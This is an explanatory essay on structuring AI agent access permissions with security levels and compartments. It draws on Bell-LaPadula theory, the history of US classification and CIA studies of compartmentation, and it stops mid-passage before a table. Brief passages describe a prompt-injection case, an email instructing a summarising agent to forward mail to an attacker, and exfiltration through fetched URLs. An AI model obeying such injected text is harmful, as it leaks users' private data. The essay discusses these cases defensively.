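# Coarse Levels and Fine Compartments in AI Agent Access Permissions

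## What levels and compartments are, and how they combine

An AI agent chooses and carries out a series of actions to reach a goal that a person has set. Whoever deploys an agent has to decide what it may read and do, and levels and compartments are two old ways of setting those limits. Levels rank information by how sensitive it is, and an agent with access to one level also has access to everything below it. Compartments sort information into separate categories, such as personnel files and client contracts, and an agent can be admitted to some categories and not to others. Governments have used both to protect secrets for about a century, usually in combination, and computer scientists have had an exact account of how the two fit together since the 1970s.

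### Agents, tools and grants

A language model by itself only produces text. It becomes an agent when the software around it supplies tools, which are operations it can call, such as reading a file, sending a message or changing a record. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual arrangement. The software gives the model the conversation so far and a description of the available tools. The model returns either ordinary text or a request to call a tool with particular arguments. If it returns a request, the software runs the call, adds the result to the conversation and queries the model again, repeating this until the model produces a final reply. The software is the natural place for a permission check because the model can only request a call, and the software can decline to run it.

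How far an agent reaches depends a good deal on its user. People are already signed in to their mail, their bank and their employer's document store in their browser, so an agent running there can act through whatever accounts its user has open. In May 2026 Google introduced WebMCP, a proposed web standard on trial in Chrome 149 that lets websites offer tools directly to an agent in the browser. *Access Control for Agentic AI* (Wei and Xiong, 2026) treats WebMCP as part of a wider redesign of the web for users that are not people. Controls on connections between agents and outside services are often crude. Wei and Xiong cite a 2026 measurement of servers using the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for these connections, which found that about two in five of 7,973 live remote servers exposed their tools without authentication. Some of those servers may offer nothing worth protecting,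 so the figure is not a count of breaches.

*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) distinguishes what an agent can call from what it is allowed to do. A user has some authority over her files and accounts. A grant gives part of that authority to an agent, under stated conditions, for one task, session or role. If the grant leaves an action undecided, the application can prompt a person to allow or refuse that one action while the agent is running.

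Over-access is any access a grant gives an agent beyond what its task needs. Overreach is any action the agent takes beyond what its user asked for. An agent with much over-access may never overreach, and a narrow grant does not prevent overreach, since an agent allowed to send a single message can still send the wrong one.

### Three levels, and the compartments beside them

*Executive Order 13526* (2009), signed by President Obama, sets the American government's rules for classified information. The Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), part of the National Archives, oversees how agencies apply it. The order defines three levels by the damage to national security that an official could reasonably expect from unauthorized disclosure: damage for Confidential, serious damage for Secret, and exceptionally grave damage for Top Secret. The official who classifies the information must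 be able to identify or describe that damage. The marking "Unclassified" does not count as a fourth level.

A level is an estimate of harm. The government uses other rules to decide who should see the information. A clearance is the approval a person holds, which sets the highest level and the compartments open to her. Under the ISOO order, a person needs more than a clearance to see classified information. An agency must have found her eligible, she must have signed a nondisclosure agreement, and she must have a need to know. Need-to-know is a determination that she requires access to specific classified information to perform or assist in an authorized government function. Under that rule, an official who works on shipbuilding and holds a Top Secret clearance should not read a Top Secret cable about an arms negotiation.

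Someone has to make that determination for each person and each piece of information, which is slow and easy to skip. Compartments settle part of it in advance by defining a class of information and listing the people admitted to it. In the order, a formal compartment is called a special access program. Officials may create one only where a statute requires it, or where they find that the threat to the information is exceptional and that the normal criteria for its level will not protect it. The Director of National Intelligence is responsible for programs that concern intelligence sources, methods and activities, and the information inside them is called Sensitive Compartmented Information, or SCI. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, an American legal organisation for journalists, notes in *Why SCI and SAP are annoying acronyms* that this phrase does not appear in the order.

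(The order also has a list of eight subjects, from military plans to weapons of mass destruction, and a reader might take these for compartments. They are not. Information must fall under one of the eight before anyone may classify it, but the list has no bearing on who may read it afterwards.)

RCFP calls it a non-sequitur to describe compartments as "above Top Secret", as films and some journalism do. Its follow-up piece explains that control, as distinct from classification, means limiting access even among people with the same level. The official markings support RCFP's view, since a Secret page could not have a compartment if compartments ranked above Top Secret. A manual from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) allows Special Intelligence (SI), the system that protects intelligence from intercepted communications, to accompany Top Secret, Secret or Confidential.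 One of the manual's sample pages has the heading SECRET//SI. A person with a Top Secret clearance may not open such a page without a "read-in" for SI, the formal admission to that system.

Many of the narrower compartments in the ODNI manual, including GAMMA within SI, may be used only with Top Secret. This rule restricts how two separate markings combine, and elsewhere in the manual the restriction is looser or absent. The popular belief that compartments are levels above Top Secret has some basis, since someone who had seen only compartments with this restriction could easily take them for a higher level.

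### The covering rule and the join

Bell and LaPadula (1973) put all this into mathematics in *Secure Computer Systems*. They worked at MITRE, a research organisation serving the American government, and were concerned with computers where many users with different clearances shared the same data at the same time. They wanted to guarantee that no program would obtain information its user had no right to.

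A label is a pair (L, C), where L is a level and C is a set of compartments, which may be empty. Documents have labels, and a clearance has the same form. The covering rule is then:

(L1, C1) covers (L2, C2) if and only if L1 ≥ L2 and C1 ⊇ C2.

The clearance must be at least as high as the document's level, and it must include every compartment on the document. Exceeding one requirement does not make up for failing the other, so labels cannot all be ranked in a single order. For example, (Top Secret, no compartments) has a higher level than (Secret, {SI}) but lacks the SI compartment. Neither covers the other, so neither can be called "more" access.

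Combining two items calls for an operation on labels, the join:

(L1, C1) joined with (L2, C2) = (the higher of L1 and L2, C1 ∪ C2).

Combining two labels gives a label with the higher of the two levels and all the compartments of both. It is the lowest label that covers both, so anyone cleared for the combination could have read each part separately. US classified documents follow the same rule: each paragraph has its own marking, and under the ODNI manual the page heading takes the highest level and every SCI marking found in the paragraphs. If a page has a Top Secret paragraph with no compartment and a Secret paragraph marked SI, its heading is TOP SECRET//SI, a label that neither paragraph has. An officer with Top Secret clearance but not SI could read only the first paragraph, and an officer with Secret and SI could read only the second, so neither may read the whole page.

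New documents inherit labels in the same way. Derivative classification means labelling a new document by carrying over the labels of its sources or by following a guide, and the ISOO order applies it to anyone who paraphrases, restates or summarizes classified material. Expiry dates also combine by a kind of join, since a document with several sources takes the longest classification period among them. These rules are relevant to office agents because summarizing other people's documents is a large part of their work.

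The join can also be described in terms of readers. Costa and colleagues use labels that list the people allowed to read an item. If A, B and C may read one document and B, C and D may read another, only B and C may read a text drawn from both. Taking the intersection of the sets of readers is equivalent to taking the union of the restrictions.

The join of any number of unclassified labels is unclassified. Under the ISOO order, however, officials may classify a compilation of individually unclassified items if the collection reveals an association that the items do not. The join therefore gives the minimum protection a combination should have, and a combination may need more.

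The opposite operation takes the lower level and only the compartments that two labels share. It is useful when an agent works on a user's behalf, because users can pass on only the authority they already have. Suppose a user's clearance is (Restricted, {HR, Legal}) and her company has approved the agent for (Restricted, {Legal, Finance}). The agent should get (Restricted, {Legal}) when it works for her. If it kept its full clearance, she could have it fetch Finance documents that she isn't allowed to open herself.

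### No reading up, no writing down

The covering rule by itself governs reading. A subject, Bell and LaPadula's term for a running program acting for a user, may read an object only if the subject's clearance covers the object's label. People usually shorten this to "no reading up", but it also bans reading from compartments the clearance doesn't include.

That leaves a gap, which Bell and LaPadula found in the closing pages of the same report. Suppose a program reads something more sensitive than a file it has permission to append to, then appends what it read to that file. A second program, with clearance for the file's original label and nothing higher, can now read the sensitive information, even though both programs stayed within their permissions. So writing needs a rule as well. In the later volumes of their work, they generalized this rule and named it the star property, also known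 as "no writing down": a subject that can read at one label may write only to objects whose labels cover that one.

Taken literally, the rule would stop a general with a Top Secret clearance from sending an unclassified note about lunch. In practice, the general can work in a session at a lower level, and an authorized official can declassify information by lowering or removing its label. The rule also restricts programs much more tightly than people. A government trusts a cleared general to leave secrets out of the note, but it has less reason to trust a program, which may contain instructions that its user has never seen and would not approve. An agent writes notes as the general does, but the rule should treat it like a program, because text it reads during a task can change what it does next.

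Dorothy Denning, a computer scientist, showed in 1976 that reading and writing are both flows of information. Reading moves information from the object to the subject, and writing moves it from the subject to the object. Either flow is safe if the label at the destination covers the label at the source. Sandhu's *Lattice-Based Access Control Models* (1993) reviews her axioms: the set of labels is finite; "may flow to" is a partial order, so some pairs of labels may not be comparable; there is a lowest label, from which information may flow anywhere; and any two labels have a join. A set of labels with these properties is a lattice. Levels with compartments are one example, and Costa and colleagues' lists of readers are another. A designer can therefore change what the labels mean and keep the same checking machinery.

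Bell and LaPadula gave a short proof by induction of what they called the Basic Security Theorem. If every current access in the starting state satisfies the covering rule, and each step adds only accesses that satisfy it and leaves all clearances and labels unchanged, then every later state is secure. They also showed that the result still holds if clearances may rise and document labels may fall while the system runs.

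A system meets the conditions of the theorem even if it answers every refused request by raising the requester's clearance until the request goes through. So does a system that refuses everybody, and Bell and LaPadula themselves warned that one could choose rules under which users never obtain any information. The theorem shows that accesses will match the labels and clearances, but not that the labels and clearances are sensible. That depends entirely on the people who set them, and most of the difficulty in real schemes is in setting them well.

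Within that limit, the old rules work on agents. Costa and colleagues built a system called FIDES that attaches labels to data and carries them through an agent's conversation. Its simplest form puts one label on the whole conversation, the join of the labels on everything the model has read so far. The model's output inherits that label because nobody can say precisely which parts of the input shaped it. Before a tool call sends information anywhere, the software checks that everyone who can read the destination is allowed to read the information. The result depends on the labels, not on how persuasive the text the model read was. However, a label on a whole conversation can only go up, which is one source of "label creep". The guarantee also covers only direct copying, so an outsider who can watch which tools the agent calls, and in what order, may still infer something from the sequence.

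Both Bell-LaPadula rules concern secrecy, so they don't stop an agent from taking instructions from the wrong person. Costa and colleagues describe a user who asks for a summary of her recent emails, one of which contains an instruction to forward her top email to an attacker. This is a prompt injection, an instruction hidden in material that the agent was only supposed to read. They add a second kind of label, trusted or untrusted, and bar consequential actions when untrusted text has influenced the choice of action. The secrecy rules also don't stop an agent from deleting a public web page, because doing so reveals no secret. Compartments for agents therefore have to cover kinds of action as well as kinds of information, so that permission to read a payroll record is separate from permission to change it. The mathematics allows this, and Bell and LaPadula gave "project numbers, access privileges"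 as examples of possible categories.

### A thousand office documents

Suppose a company gives an agent access to a store of 1,000 documents with three levels (Public, Internal and Restricted) and four compartments (HR, Legal, Finance and Clients).

| Number of documents | Level | Compartments | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | Public | none | (Public, ∅) |
| 400 | Internal | none | (Internal, ∅) |
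| 50 | Restricted | HR | (Restricted, {HR}) |
| 50 | Restricted | Legal | (Restricted, {Legal}) |
| 50 | Restricted | Finance | (Restricted, {Finance}) |
| 50 | Restricted | Clients | (Restricted, {Clients}) |

A label combines one of three levels with any subset of the four compartments, so the scheme allows 3 × 2⁴ = 48 labels. The original documents use six of them. If the agent combines documents and gives each new text the join of its sources' labels, up to 17 labels can be in use: Public, Internal, and Restricted with any of the 15 non-empty sets of compartments. The other 31 never appear on a document in this office, though some could still serve as clearances.

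A manager asks the agent for a note on why spending rose last quarter, and the company grants the agent (Restricted, {Finance}) for the task. The application lets the agent read the quarter's expense ledger, labeled (Restricted, {Finance}), because the agent's level is at least as high as the ledger's and its compartments include the ledger's. The application would also let it read an Internal memo on travel policy, because Restricted is higher than Internal and the memo has no compartments.

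The agent sees a jump in salaries in the ledger and tries to open a personnel file labeled (Restricted, {HR}). The agent's level is high enough, but its compartment set, {Finance}, does not contain HR, so the application refuses. A higher level would not have helped, even if there were one. Without any compartments, a clearance of (Restricted, ∅) opens the same documents as (Internal, ∅), because every Restricted document in this office has a compartment.

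Suppose the manager widens the grant to (Restricted, {Finance, Clients}), and the agent compares the ledger with a client's contract. The paragraph it writes is labeled with the join of the two documents' labels, (Restricted, {Finance, Clients}). An accountant cleared only for Finance can read the ledger but not the paragraph. The agent also may not post the paragraph on an Internal page. That would be writing down, because (Internal, ∅) does not cover the paragraph's label.

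The scheme is coarser than need-to-know. The manager's question required one ledger, but the grant also opened the other 49 Finance documents and everything Public and Internal. A compartment reflects somebody's judgement that Finance is relevant to the task, without any judgement about particular Finance documents. Access to the documents the question didn't require is over-access, and any numerical comparison of schemes has to count it.

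### What an agent needs is not known when access is granted

Need-to-know assumes that someone can state the need in advance. The ISOO order requires agencies to have procedures ensuring that a need for access is established before anyone begins the paperwork for a clearance. This is often feasible for an official, because a supervisor can say roughly which files the duties of her post involve.

The user gives an agent a goal, and the agent works out the steps. Zhou and Zhang describe an assistant that has to prepare a report from approved records and deliver it to a named recipient. It can process the records on the company's own machines or send them to an outside service. Both routes produce the report, but only the second discloses the records to another company. The user has not chosen between them and very likely does not know there was a choice. The agent may not have chosen a route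 either when its access was granted, because it can discover a document or a better tool partway through the task.

This undermines the usual advice of least privilege, which is to give a program only the permissions it needs. Wei and Xiong observe that permissions can exactly fit the plan that uses the outside service and still be too broad, because the local plan never needed the disclosure. The permissions needed depend on the plan, and the agent chooses the plan. As they put it, "An agent is a subject that writes its own program." They say earlier theories of access control assumed that code the user trusts had already fixed the set of requests.

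Wei and Xiong may draw the contrast too sharply. Human officials also improvise. An investigator who opens a case does not know which files she will want months later, and nobody concludes from this that need-to-know is meaningless for her. But she generally has to ask someone for each new file and give a reason, and she has signed an agreement and been warned of the penalties for misusing what she learns. An agent has no career to lose, and it can generate requests far faster than anyone can weigh them. Wei and Xiong's case is also conceptual, and they acknowledge that they have not yet measured how their proposed model performs in deployment.

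However sharp the contrast is, a deployer faces the same choice. The deployer can grant broad access at the start and accept that it will cover documents the task may never use, or grant narrow access and have somebody judge each new request the agent makes. In the invented office, the agent, not the manager, decided that the salary figures called for a personnel file. The request shows that the agent's current plan includes the file, but not whether the manager's question could have been answered without it, or whether a line in a document the agent had just read prompted the request.

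## Deciding how many levels to have

Each extra level adds a boundary that people must apply to every document, but with fewer levels, each step up gives an agent access to more at once. The American government has used one, three and four levels at different times since 1912, and since the 1990s official bodies have repeatedly urged it to merge some of its current three.

### From one level to four, and back to three

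The American army started with a single category, "confidential". In February 1912 the War Department ordered officers to keep confidential records under lock, give each a serial number and keep lists of the numbers, according to Relyea's *Security Classified and Controlled Information* (2008), a history written for Congress. The army gave up this registry as it grew after the United States entered the First World War, because it had too many records to track individually. In November 1917 the headquarters of its expeditionary force introduced three levels of marking instead.

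President Roosevelt's order of March 1940 adopted the three markings the army and navy already used: Secret, Confidential and Restricted. (Restricted was the lowest of these, but it is the highest in the previous section's invented office.) The order did not define them, and the definitions in a wartime regulation of 1942 hardly form a single scale of harm. Disclosing Secret information might endanger national security or seriously injure the nation, while disclosing Confidential information would only make the government less effective in fighting the war. Restricted covered matters of administrative privacy and information that officials would have marked Confidential if they had not wanted it to circulate more widely.

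The fourth level, Top Secret, is older than President Truman's order of February 1950, to which histories often date it. Quist, in *Classification Under Executive Orders*, traces it to a wartime agreement with Britain on common definitions, under which civilian agencies received instructions in March 1944 to add Top Secret to their markings. Relyea says Truman's order brought American categories into line with those of allies. The order listed four levels and, like Roosevelt's, defined none of them.

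A second Truman order, in September 1951, extended classification to every agency of the executive branch in peacetime, and the press and public objected to the discretion it gave. In November 1953, President Eisenhower replaced it with an order that dropped Restricted and defined each of the other three levels separately. His order also removed the power to classify from 28 bodies and limited it to the agency head in 17 others. Every later order has kept the same three levels, and the Information Security Oversight Office's *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025) describes the system as largely unchanged for over seventy years.

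The government added a level so that its markings would match an ally's, and dropped one to limit officials who had too much freedom to classify. Neither Quist nor Relyea mentions any test of how many grades of harm an official can tell apart.

### Whether officials can tell adjacent levels apart

The three definitions differ only by a word or two: "damage", "serious damage" and "exceptionally grave damage". A good test of whether officials apply them consistently would give several officials the same unmarked documents and count how often they chose the same level. The government's annual statistics instead record how often officials used each level, and they are easy to misread.

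In fiscal year 1987, 51 percent of original classification decisions (those that classify information for the first time) were Secret and 48 percent were Confidential. A year later, 31 percent were Secret and 68 percent were Confidential. If officials had really changed their minds that much within a year, the boundary between the two levels would mean very little.

The oversight office did not believe they had. Most of the decisions came from the Defense Department, which estimated its total from a sample. The Information Security Oversight Office's *1987 Report to the President* (1988) explains that the department counted decisions in two separate weeks and multiplied the sum by 26. Both weeks happened to include heavy naval activity connected with operations in the Persian Gulf. The department sampled four weeks the following year, but the problem remained. According to the Information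 Security Oversight Office's *1988 Report to the President* (1989), the shift between levels came from the Navy's figures, and the Navy had warned that its results were "not considered valid for meaningful statistical analysis."

The agency figures in the two reports bear this out:

| Agency | Secret share of original decisions, 1987 | Secret share, 1988 |
|---|---|---|
| Defense | 52% | 28% |
| CIA | 65% | 68% |
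| State | 24% | 25% |
| Justice | 93% | 93% |
| All agencies | 51% | 31% |

Outside the Defense Department the share of Secret barely moved, so the fall from 51 to 31 percent doesn't show whether officials can tell Secret from Confidential. Justice used Secret almost all the time and State about a quarter of the time, but the two departments handle different material, and the figures can't show whether the gap comes from the material or from habit.

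The office also reviewed documents itself. In 1988 its analysts examined 8,511, of which 51 percent were Secret and 46 percent Confidential. They judged that 86 had at least some information marked at too high a level, and that one had information marked at too low a level. This error rate of about 1 percent may be too low, because the analysts were checking existing markings, which is easier than classifying an unmarked copy. The office also warned that its samples were not fully representative and that some of its judgements were subjective. These limitations do less to explain why almost all the errors were in the same direction. If officials had simply found the boundary between levels unclear, they should have marked information too low as well as too high.

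The office attributed part of this to officials who chose Secret because they lacked confidence in the protection that Confidential gave, and to others who wanted to avoid the extra administrative work of Top Secret. In both cases, officials chose the level for how the material would be handled, so it is only a loose estimate of harm.

More than twenty years later, the Public Interest Declassification Board, which advises the president and Congress, reached a similar view. Its 2012 report, *Transforming the Security Classification System*, found that officials often could not distinguish the criteria for Confidential from those for Secret, and that they defaulted to the higher level. The Board thought the line between Confidential and unclassified was even harder to draw. It relied on a study of the system and meetings with officials, without any blind grading. Confidential's share of all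 decisions fell from 40 percent in 1988, by the same shaky counts, to 15.2 percent in fiscal year 2011. That fits the Board's account, but a change in the kind of information agencies produce could also explain the drop.

The written rule for doubtful cases can matter as much as the definitions of the levels. President Carter's 1978 order required officials in doubt to use the less restrictive level, or not to classify at all. President Reagan's 1982 order required them to protect the information at the higher level until an authorized official decided, within thirty days. The definitions of Secret and Top Secret stayed the same, but officials would have handled the same borderline document differently under the two orders. The order now in force again requires the less restrictive choice when there is significant doubt. A company that labels documents for its agents also needs a rule for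 doubtful cases, because somebody will have to label the borderline documents.

### Proposals to merge levels

The most thorough argument against the three levels is in *Classification Management*, a chapter of the Joint Security Commission's February 1994 report to the Secretary of Defense and the Director of Central Intelligence (Joint Security Commission, 1994). The commission made three objections. First, reasonable people disagree about degrees of damage. Second, the level does not determine how well the government protects a document, since a Secret document inside a compartment gets more protection than a Top Secret one outside. Third, the level does not determine how long information needs protection. An invasion date may be Top Secret for a few days, while the name of a confidential source may be only Secret but need protection for decades.

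The commission concluded that information is either classified or it isn't, so it proposed one level with two degrees of protection. General protection would cover what was then Confidential and Secret, and any cleared person could decide whether to pass such information to another. Special protection would cover most Top Secret and compartmented information, with a list of approved readers for each body of material.

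Three years later, a commission chaired by Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan observed in *Rethinking Classification* (1997) that officials would still have to choose between two degrees of protection, so the single level would leave them with much the same decision. The commission reported that 71 percent of classified information was Secret, 20 percent Confidential and 9 percent Top Secret. It found no evidence that changing the number of levels would reduce the amount that officials classify.

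The second finding is a good reason to doubt that merging levels will cure secrecy. The first is only partly fair, because the 1994 plan allowed special protection only for clearly defined categories of information. The commission suggested nine, such as human sources and the design of weapons of mass destruction. An official would have asked what kind of information this was and whether disclosure would do a particular harm, instead of weighing "serious" against "exceptionally grave" harm. The upper degree would have worked much like a set of compartments, as Restricted does in the invented office. The government never adopted the plan, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Advisory Board Urges White House to Lead Secrecy Reform* records that it was "ultimately abandoned as unworkable."

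The Board's 2012 report revived the idea of two levels, keeping Top Secret and replacing the others with a single lower level. Its best argument was that the government already ran only two systems of protection, with two kinds of clearance investigation, two standards of physical storage and two sets of computer networks. A third level therefore made officials draw a distinction that changed little about how anyone handled the document. The Board expected much of what had been Confidential to go unmarked, and did not want the lower level simply to combine Confidential and Secret.

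The difficulty with merging levels was that agencies did not all use the same two. Some used almost only Confidential and Secret, and others Secret and Top Secret. The State Department marked 61 percent of its original decisions Confidential, many of them records of diplomatic conversations. The Department of Energy handled nuclear information under separate laws that gave some Confidential documents roughly the protection other agencies gave Secret ones. A merger would change almost nothing for an intelligence agency but would force State to reconsider most of what it classifies.

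In April 2014 Britain replaced five protective markings with three levels, Official, Secret and Top Secret, after considering a scheme with two. Official covers most government business, and staff can add the word "Sensitive" to Official documents that need tighter handling. The number of distinctions therefore fell by less than the number of levels, and the "Sensitive" marking suggests that Official alone was too coarse for some of the material it covers.

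In a March 2016 memo, James Clapper, the American Director of National Intelligence, told his agencies that Britain had dropped its Confidential level "without impact", as KSL reported in *Intelligence agencies consider striking 'confidential' label*. This was one official's assessment, made while he was considering the same step, and it included no measure of impact. The memo asked agencies to study whether they could eliminate Confidential and make other changes, such as adopting a single classification guide for all of them (Federation of American Scientists, 2016). Five agencies and Clapper's own office replied, and the United States kept the Confidential level. The *Supplemental Study to the Fiscal Year 2017 Fundamental Classification Guidance Review*, from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, summarizes their answers.

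In July 2024 Senators Gary Peters and John Cornyn introduced a bill that would have the president set up a task force whose duties would include phasing out Confidential. Unredacted (2024), the blog of the National Security Archive, a private research group, links the proposal to the hope that two levels would be more usable. The three levels were still in force in August 2026, when the oversight office described them in *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions*. The Public Interest Declassification Board may also have moved on from the idea. Its *Annual Report to Congress for Calendar Year 2025* (2026) includes modernizing the classification system and its records among the Board's priorities for 2026, but not changing the number of levels.

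### The tiers that agents get

Most ranked access levels in software rank actions, and a common arrangement has three levels called read, write and administer. An agent with read access can open whatever the account can open. Write access also lets it create, change and often delete those items. Administer access also lets it change settings and control others' access, and possibly its own.

The last step, from write to administer access, differs in kind from the one before it because an agent that can administer may be able to expand its own access, in which case the original grant limits very little. An agent that can only write may damage any document it has access to, but it can't expand the access the deployer gave it.

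Reading and writing don't form a natural ranking. An agent that files expense claims needs to add records but has no reason to read everyone else's, while one that checks backups needs to read everything without changing it. On a single ladder with writing above reading, the expense agent must have read access to get write access. "Read only" can also sound safer than it is. If an agent can read private files and also fetch web pages, a prompt injection may get it to put private text into the address of a page it requests.

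Coding agents also have ordered permission levels. In 2025 Anthropic's Claude Code had a plan mode, in which it could read a project and propose changes but not make them. In the default mode, the next level up, it could edit files and run commands after asking the user. The third mode let it edit files without asking, though it still asked about most commands, and the top mode skipped the prompts. OpenAI's Codex had two separate settings that year. One controlled what the agent could access. Its lowest level allowed only reading, the next allowed writing inside the project folder, with network access off unless the user turned it on, and the highest removed all restrictions except those on the user's own account. The other setting controlled when the agent had to ask. Vendors revise these modes often, so current versions may differ.

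A higher government clearance lets a person read more, whereas most of the steps above plan mode in Claude Code removed a human check and left the list of possible actions much the same. A user tired of prompts might move up a level without noticing that the agent could now run a command she would have refused. Separate settings for what the agent can reach and when it must ask are more work to learn than a single setting, but a deployer may well want to choose them independently. An agent confined to a disposable copy of a project can reasonably run without prompts, but one working on live customer records probably shouldn't, even if it can touch only a few of them.

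### What one more level buys

People can remember two or three levels and apply them without consulting a manual. An auditor can check the labels quickly, because a label could be wrong at only one or two boundaries. Each added level reduces these advantages and brings less benefit than the one before it.

A small calculation shows how fast. Suppose access depends on level alone, and a task needs one document, with every document equally likely to be the one. The grant has to reach that document's level, so it also opens everything at the same level and below. If s₁, s₂, … are the shares of documents at each level, the average share that a grant opens is

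(1 + s₁² + s₂² + …) / 2.

A second document picked at random has the same level as the needed one with probability s₁² + s₂² + …, and in that case the grant opens it. If the levels differ, the second document is equally likely to be the higher or the lower of the two, so the grant opens it half the time.

The invented office has 400 Public, 400 Internal and 200 Restricted documents. Leaving its compartments aside, these illustrative figures follow:

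| Levels | Documents at each level | Average number opened |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 800, 200 | 840 |
| 3 | 400, 400, 200 | 680 |
| 4 | 400, 400, 100, 100 | 670 |

The second and third levels each close off 160 documents on average, but the fourth closes off only ten because it splits a group that was already small. Splitting one of the larger groups would close off more, but no number of levels can bring the average number of documents left open below half the store.

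The Moynihan Commission's shares give an average of about 78 percent, and folding Confidential into Secret would raise it to about 92 percent. That increase is a weaker argument for keeping three levels than it looks, because the merger would make little difference to officials in practice. The Joint Security Commission noted that agencies had no separate clearance standard for Confidential and Secret. An agent's software, however, can enforce every boundary it has labels for, so a level that did little for a government might still be useful to a company, provided its staff apply the labels consistently.

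The government's experience gives some reason to doubt that they will. Suppose the office's staff are unsure about 40 of the Internal documents and mark them Restricted to be safe. This protects them from agents with lower grants. But an agent with a legitimate need for one of them now requires a Restricted grant, which opens all 1,000 documents, including the 200 that really are sensitive. If the document had stayed Internal, the agent could have used an Internal grant, which would have opened only 800.

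A deployer can check whether the software would treat items differently on either side of a proposed level's boundary, and whether two employees labelling the same items separately would usually agree. According to the Board, the line between Confidential and Secret did poorly on the first check, and the government's published figures don't measure agreement between labellers. A level that passes both checks is probably worth having. However, an agent that needs one Restricted ledger will still get access to every other Restricted document, and adding levels above or below Restricted will not change that.

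## Deciding how many compartments to have

Compartments can separate one Restricted ledger from the other Restricted documents, but somebody has to decide who enters each compartment, keep its member list up to date, and notice when a person outside needs something inside. American intelligence agencies have made this tradeoff since the 1940s. Official reviews describe some compartments so tightly controlled that people who needed a report never saw it, and others so large that admission meant little.

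### From nine readers to 130,000

In 1941 American codebreakers could read encrypted Japanese messages. On 23 June, army and navy intelligence agreed to limit the decrypted messages to nine people, essentially the top civilian and military officials concerned with national security. The commanders in Hawaii did not regularly receive them, and in December Japan attacked the fleet at Pearl Harbor. *A Critique of the Codeword Compartment in the CIA* (CIA, 1977) attributed the failure at Pearl Harbor in large part to the mishandling of compartmented intelligence.

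Because of the secrecy, Japan kept using its main diplomatic cipher until the end of the war, which it would hardly have done if it had known that Americans were reading it. Giving the decrypted messages to more people might not have prevented the surprise, because nobody had combined the messages into a meaningful whole or compared them with information from other sources. A commander who received a few each week would still have had to work out what they meant.

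Access to decrypted messages widened during the war. In 1941 the navy's decryption unit had 300 staff and the army's had fewer than 400. By the end of the war the navy's had about 6,000 and the army's more than 10,000 in Washington alone, and thousands of other people received their reports. In 1946 an agreement, now known to be with Britain, made communications intelligence (COMINT) a formal compartment with rules for handling, storing and exchanging it. Today's SI marking descends from that compartment. The CIA's U-2 spy plane led to a second compartment in the mid-1950s, TALENT, for photographs taken from high altitude. A presidential directive of August 1960 widened TALENT and created a subcompartment, KEYHOLE, for information from satellites.

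Each new way of collecting intelligence required more engineers, photograph interpreters and analysts, who all needed access. According to CIA's *Security Compartmentation* (1975), about 130,000 people held COMINT clearances in June 1973 and about 70,000 held TALENT-KEYHOLE clearances in July 1975. Those figures exclude the many people who no longer had access. The paper repeats a complaint that so many people had access to the main compartments that "little real compartmentation exists."

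Size alone doesn't prove the complaint right, since satellite photographs may have been useful to 70,000 people. But nine readers can all know one another, and if one of them leaks, there are few suspects. When a compartment had 130,000 members, the government depended on the background investigation that let each person in, much as it did for an ordinary Top Secret clearance.

### What the CIA found among its own staff

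For the 1977 critique, the CIA collected questionnaires from 163 employees, interviewed officers in every directorate and read earlier studies. The respondents were not a random sample, though the study described them as representative of the agency's directorates, jobs, grades and lengths of service. Among the respondents, 131 had access to at least one compartment and 78 to more than two. For security reasons, the study dealt mainly with the three largest systems, and the public text still omits the name of one.

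By 1975 most of the intelligence reports that reached CIA staff were compartmented. The agency's central reference office distributed 444,870 compartmented reports that year and 98,551 others. About 86 percent of employees had access to COMINT, 60 percent to TALENT-KEYHOLE and 40 percent to the unnamed system. COMINT therefore excluded very few people inside the CIA. Both COMINT and TALENT-KEYHOLE did more to separate the CIA from other departments. Few State Department officials had clearance for satellite photographs, and some analysts who could have used them never asked because they did not know the photographs were available.

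Of the questionnaire's respondents, 73 percent said they regularly received codeword information, the CIA's term for material in these compartments, and had not been denied it. The study concluded from this that compartments did not look like a serious problem for the agency. The figure deserves some caution because employees cannot report being refused documents they have never heard of, and the survey left out people at other agencies, who had less access.

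In the interviews, people who worked closely with the compartments gave a more mixed account. The CIA had a fixed number of places in two of the navy's small compartments, set with little regard to how many analysts needed them. By one estimate, the CIA staff working on electronic signals needed ten times as many places in one of these compartments as they had. Managers coped by formally admitting analysts, then removing them to admit others. Each person who passed through learned some of the secrets, so the fixed number of places did not limit how many people knew them.

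Nobody at the CIA could look up all the compartments that a given employee had been cleared for. One branch kept records for the three main systems and a few foreign ones, while control officers across the agency kept the rest. Counting the compartments was just as hard, because it was difficult to find anyone who was cleared for all of them or even knew they all existed. Employees with many approvals had trouble remembering which ones they held. Even the agency's specialist advisers on markings struggled when a document involved two compartments. Compartments should at least allow an organisation to determine who can read a particular document, and an organisation in this position cannot do so reliably.

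Compartments also changed how people behaved. Letters on employees' badges showed which compartments they could enter, and these became a mark of status. Some employees collected clearances and lost sight of need-to-know. Others believed that admission to a compartment certified their need to know everything in it. An ambitious analyst who was excluded might treat it as a challenge and get the information through friends. A timid analyst might keep quiet in a discussion after hearing that she lacked the clearances to judge. An earlier study that the CIA cites found that Top Secret documents in COMINT channels were less tightly controlled than ordinary Top Secret documents, apparently because so much material passed through those channels.

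Some evidence pointed the other way. According to the study, few employees would dare take codeword material home, even among those who took other classified papers. The study also concluded that broad access had apparently caused no significant security problems. That conclusion did not hold up for long. In 1978 William Kampiles, a former CIA watch officer, sold the Soviet Union a reconnaissance satellite manual that he had taken from headquarters.

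### Dividing by source or by subject

Most of these compartments corresponded to a method of collection. Intercepted messages went into one and satellite photographs into another, although an analyst studying a Soviet missile might need both. The 1977 study describes an analyst with a spy's unconfirmed report of a new missile. A satellite photograph could settle the matter, but to request one she has to know roughly what the satellites can do. If the angle of the sun spoils the first picture, she has to know that she can ask for another at a different time of day. The rules placed that knowledge in a compartment for the people who ran the satellites, and treated her as a consumer of finished photographs.

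A small calculation shows why the choice of dividing line matters. Suppose the invented office spreads its 200 Restricted documents evenly over m compartments, and a task needs k of them. If each needed document is equally likely to be in any compartment, independently of the others, a given compartment contains none of them with probability (1 − 1/m)ᵏ. The grant must therefore include, on average,

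m × (1 − (1 − 1/m)ᵏ) compartments.

These illustrative figures are for a task that needs three documents. The last column assumes instead that the office has divided its documents by task, so all three are in the same compartment.

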